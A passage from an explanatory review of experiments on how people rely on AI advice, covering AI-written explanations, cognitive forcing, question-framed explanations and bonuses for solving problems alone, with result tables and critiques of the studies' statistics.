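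Bansal and colleagues (2021) found no detectable benefit from explaining the AI's answers to law-exam questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) returned to these questions with a newer model and found a large benefit. Eighty science and engineering students, in four groups of 20, answered ten difficult questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers picked questions so that the advice was right on six and wrong on four. Students earned ten Israeli shekels per correct answer.

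| | Advice alone | Probabilities | Expert explanations | ChatGPT-5 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 62.5% | 55.0% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Accuracy | 48.5% | 47.0% | 55.5% | 72.5% |

Participants who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group (p < 0.001). They were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, but no group worked unaided, so the experiment can't establish complementary performance.

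About two thirds of the gain over advice alone came from better use of right advice. When the AI was wrong, people with explanations still found the correct answer less than half the time. In some of the remaining cases, they may have rejected the AI's answer but chosen another wrong one. Cohen and colleagues don't report how often that happened, so it is unclear how much the explanations reduced overreliance. They also report identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from wrong advice, so one set is probably a copying error.

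Much of the benefit may come from how the researchers obtained the explanations. They asked ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences on each of the four answers, explaining what it said and how it related to the argument. They showed the output unedited, so participants apparently read something about the correct answer even when the AI recommended a different one. This is closer to an analysis of the whole question than to a defence of one answer. The participants came from a university in Israel and nobody tested their English, so some may have benefited from having difficult English sentences restated plainly, whatever the explanation said about the answer.

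The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment and again had little effect, which makes it less likely that the new participants or questions alone produced the large gain. But the two sets of explanations differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the new experiment whether the newer model, the coverage of all four answers or the restatement mattered most.

Explanations did not help in the same way with visual puzzles, in which people pick the shape that completes a pattern. Cohen and colleagues gave 27 students the AI's answer and then an explanation. The students' accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the answer and stayed at 49% after the explanation, although their confidence went up. In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who read a language model's explanations were right on 16% of the puzzles the model got wrong, compared with 38% for those who saw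 probabilities, a difference just short of significance across the groups (p = 0.055). The puzzle experiments used older models than the law exam did, so the type of task may not be the only reason the results differ. But with a written account of a visual pattern, as with a maze route in words, the reader has to translate the text back into the picture to check it.

### Making people think before they see the answer

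Designers can also leave the explanation as it is and change how people use it. They need to test any such change on both right and wrong advice, because people who simply trust the AI less will also accept wrong advice less often.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed *cognitive forcing* from medicine, where a step such as a checklist or a pause interrupts quick judgements. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

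When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the explanation immediately and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing (p = 0.003). They found the correct ingredient 8% of the time with immediate explanations and 27% of the time with cognitive forcing. People who worked without the AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so cognitive forcing restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly.

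Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 56% without cognitive forcing and 57% with it. These averages imply that people followed correct advice about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. By a rough signal-detection estimate, sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.22 to 0.49 with forcing, and response bias (c) moved from −0.47 to −0.20. Forcing therefore seems to have made people somewhat better at judging the advice and also less willing to follow it. At these rates, it would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

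Users found the systems with cognitive forcing more complex, and people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues warn that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. When the AI was wrong, this group made the best complete replacement 11% of the time with cognitive forcing and 2% without. People who enjoy it less showed no significant gain. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, so the benefit was unequal only in the harder part of the task.

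Another approach is to ask people a question instead of telling them the answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this with 204 people who judged the logic of statements. An AI that framed its explanations as questions improved their judgements more than one that explained outright. But the AI was always correct, so the experiment can't show whether questions help people reject wrong advice. A mistaken AI could ask a leading question about a flaw that doesn't exist. Researchers also have no systematic way to choose the questions, according to Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*.

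### Paying people to disagree

If people overrely on an AI because working alone isn't worth the effort, paying them a bonus for each problem they solve correctly alone should help. Holstein and colleagues' formula implies that a bonus of λ / P(H) exactly offsets the effort, where λ is the monetary cost of the effort and P(H) is the person's chance of being correct alone. If the effort costs a penny and the person succeeds half the time, the bonus should be two pence. A larger bonus would push people to work alone even when the AI is more likely to be right.

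Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people, split into three groups of 60, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. Each photograph came with the AI's answer and its confidence but no explanation. People could accept the answer or choose to solve the problem themselves. One group earned six pence per correct answer. The second earned three pence per correct answer, plus three more if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves. The third also earned three pence per correct answer, plus six more if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves and the AI was unsure.

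| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted when the AI was usually better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted when people were usually better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses reduced overreliance, but they reduced useful reliance more. People accepted much less advice in cases where the AI was usually better, especially when every photograph carried a bonus.

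The acceptance figures exaggerate the change, because many people chose to solve the problem themselves and then entered the AI's answer anyway. The rate was 45% with a bonus on every photograph, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with no bonus. One participant said they did this to collect the bonus even when the AI was right.

The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point overall and by about seven where people were usually better than the AI. The paper reports p < 0.001 for both gains, but these values look far too small. With 60 people per group, the reported effect sizes (0.09 and 0.25 standard deviations) would normally give p-values of about 0.6 and 0.2. The targeted bonus also increased mental effort, and people completed about two fewer photographs in the time available. An employer copying the scheme would need an AI whose stated confidence reliably showed when it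 was likely to be wrong.
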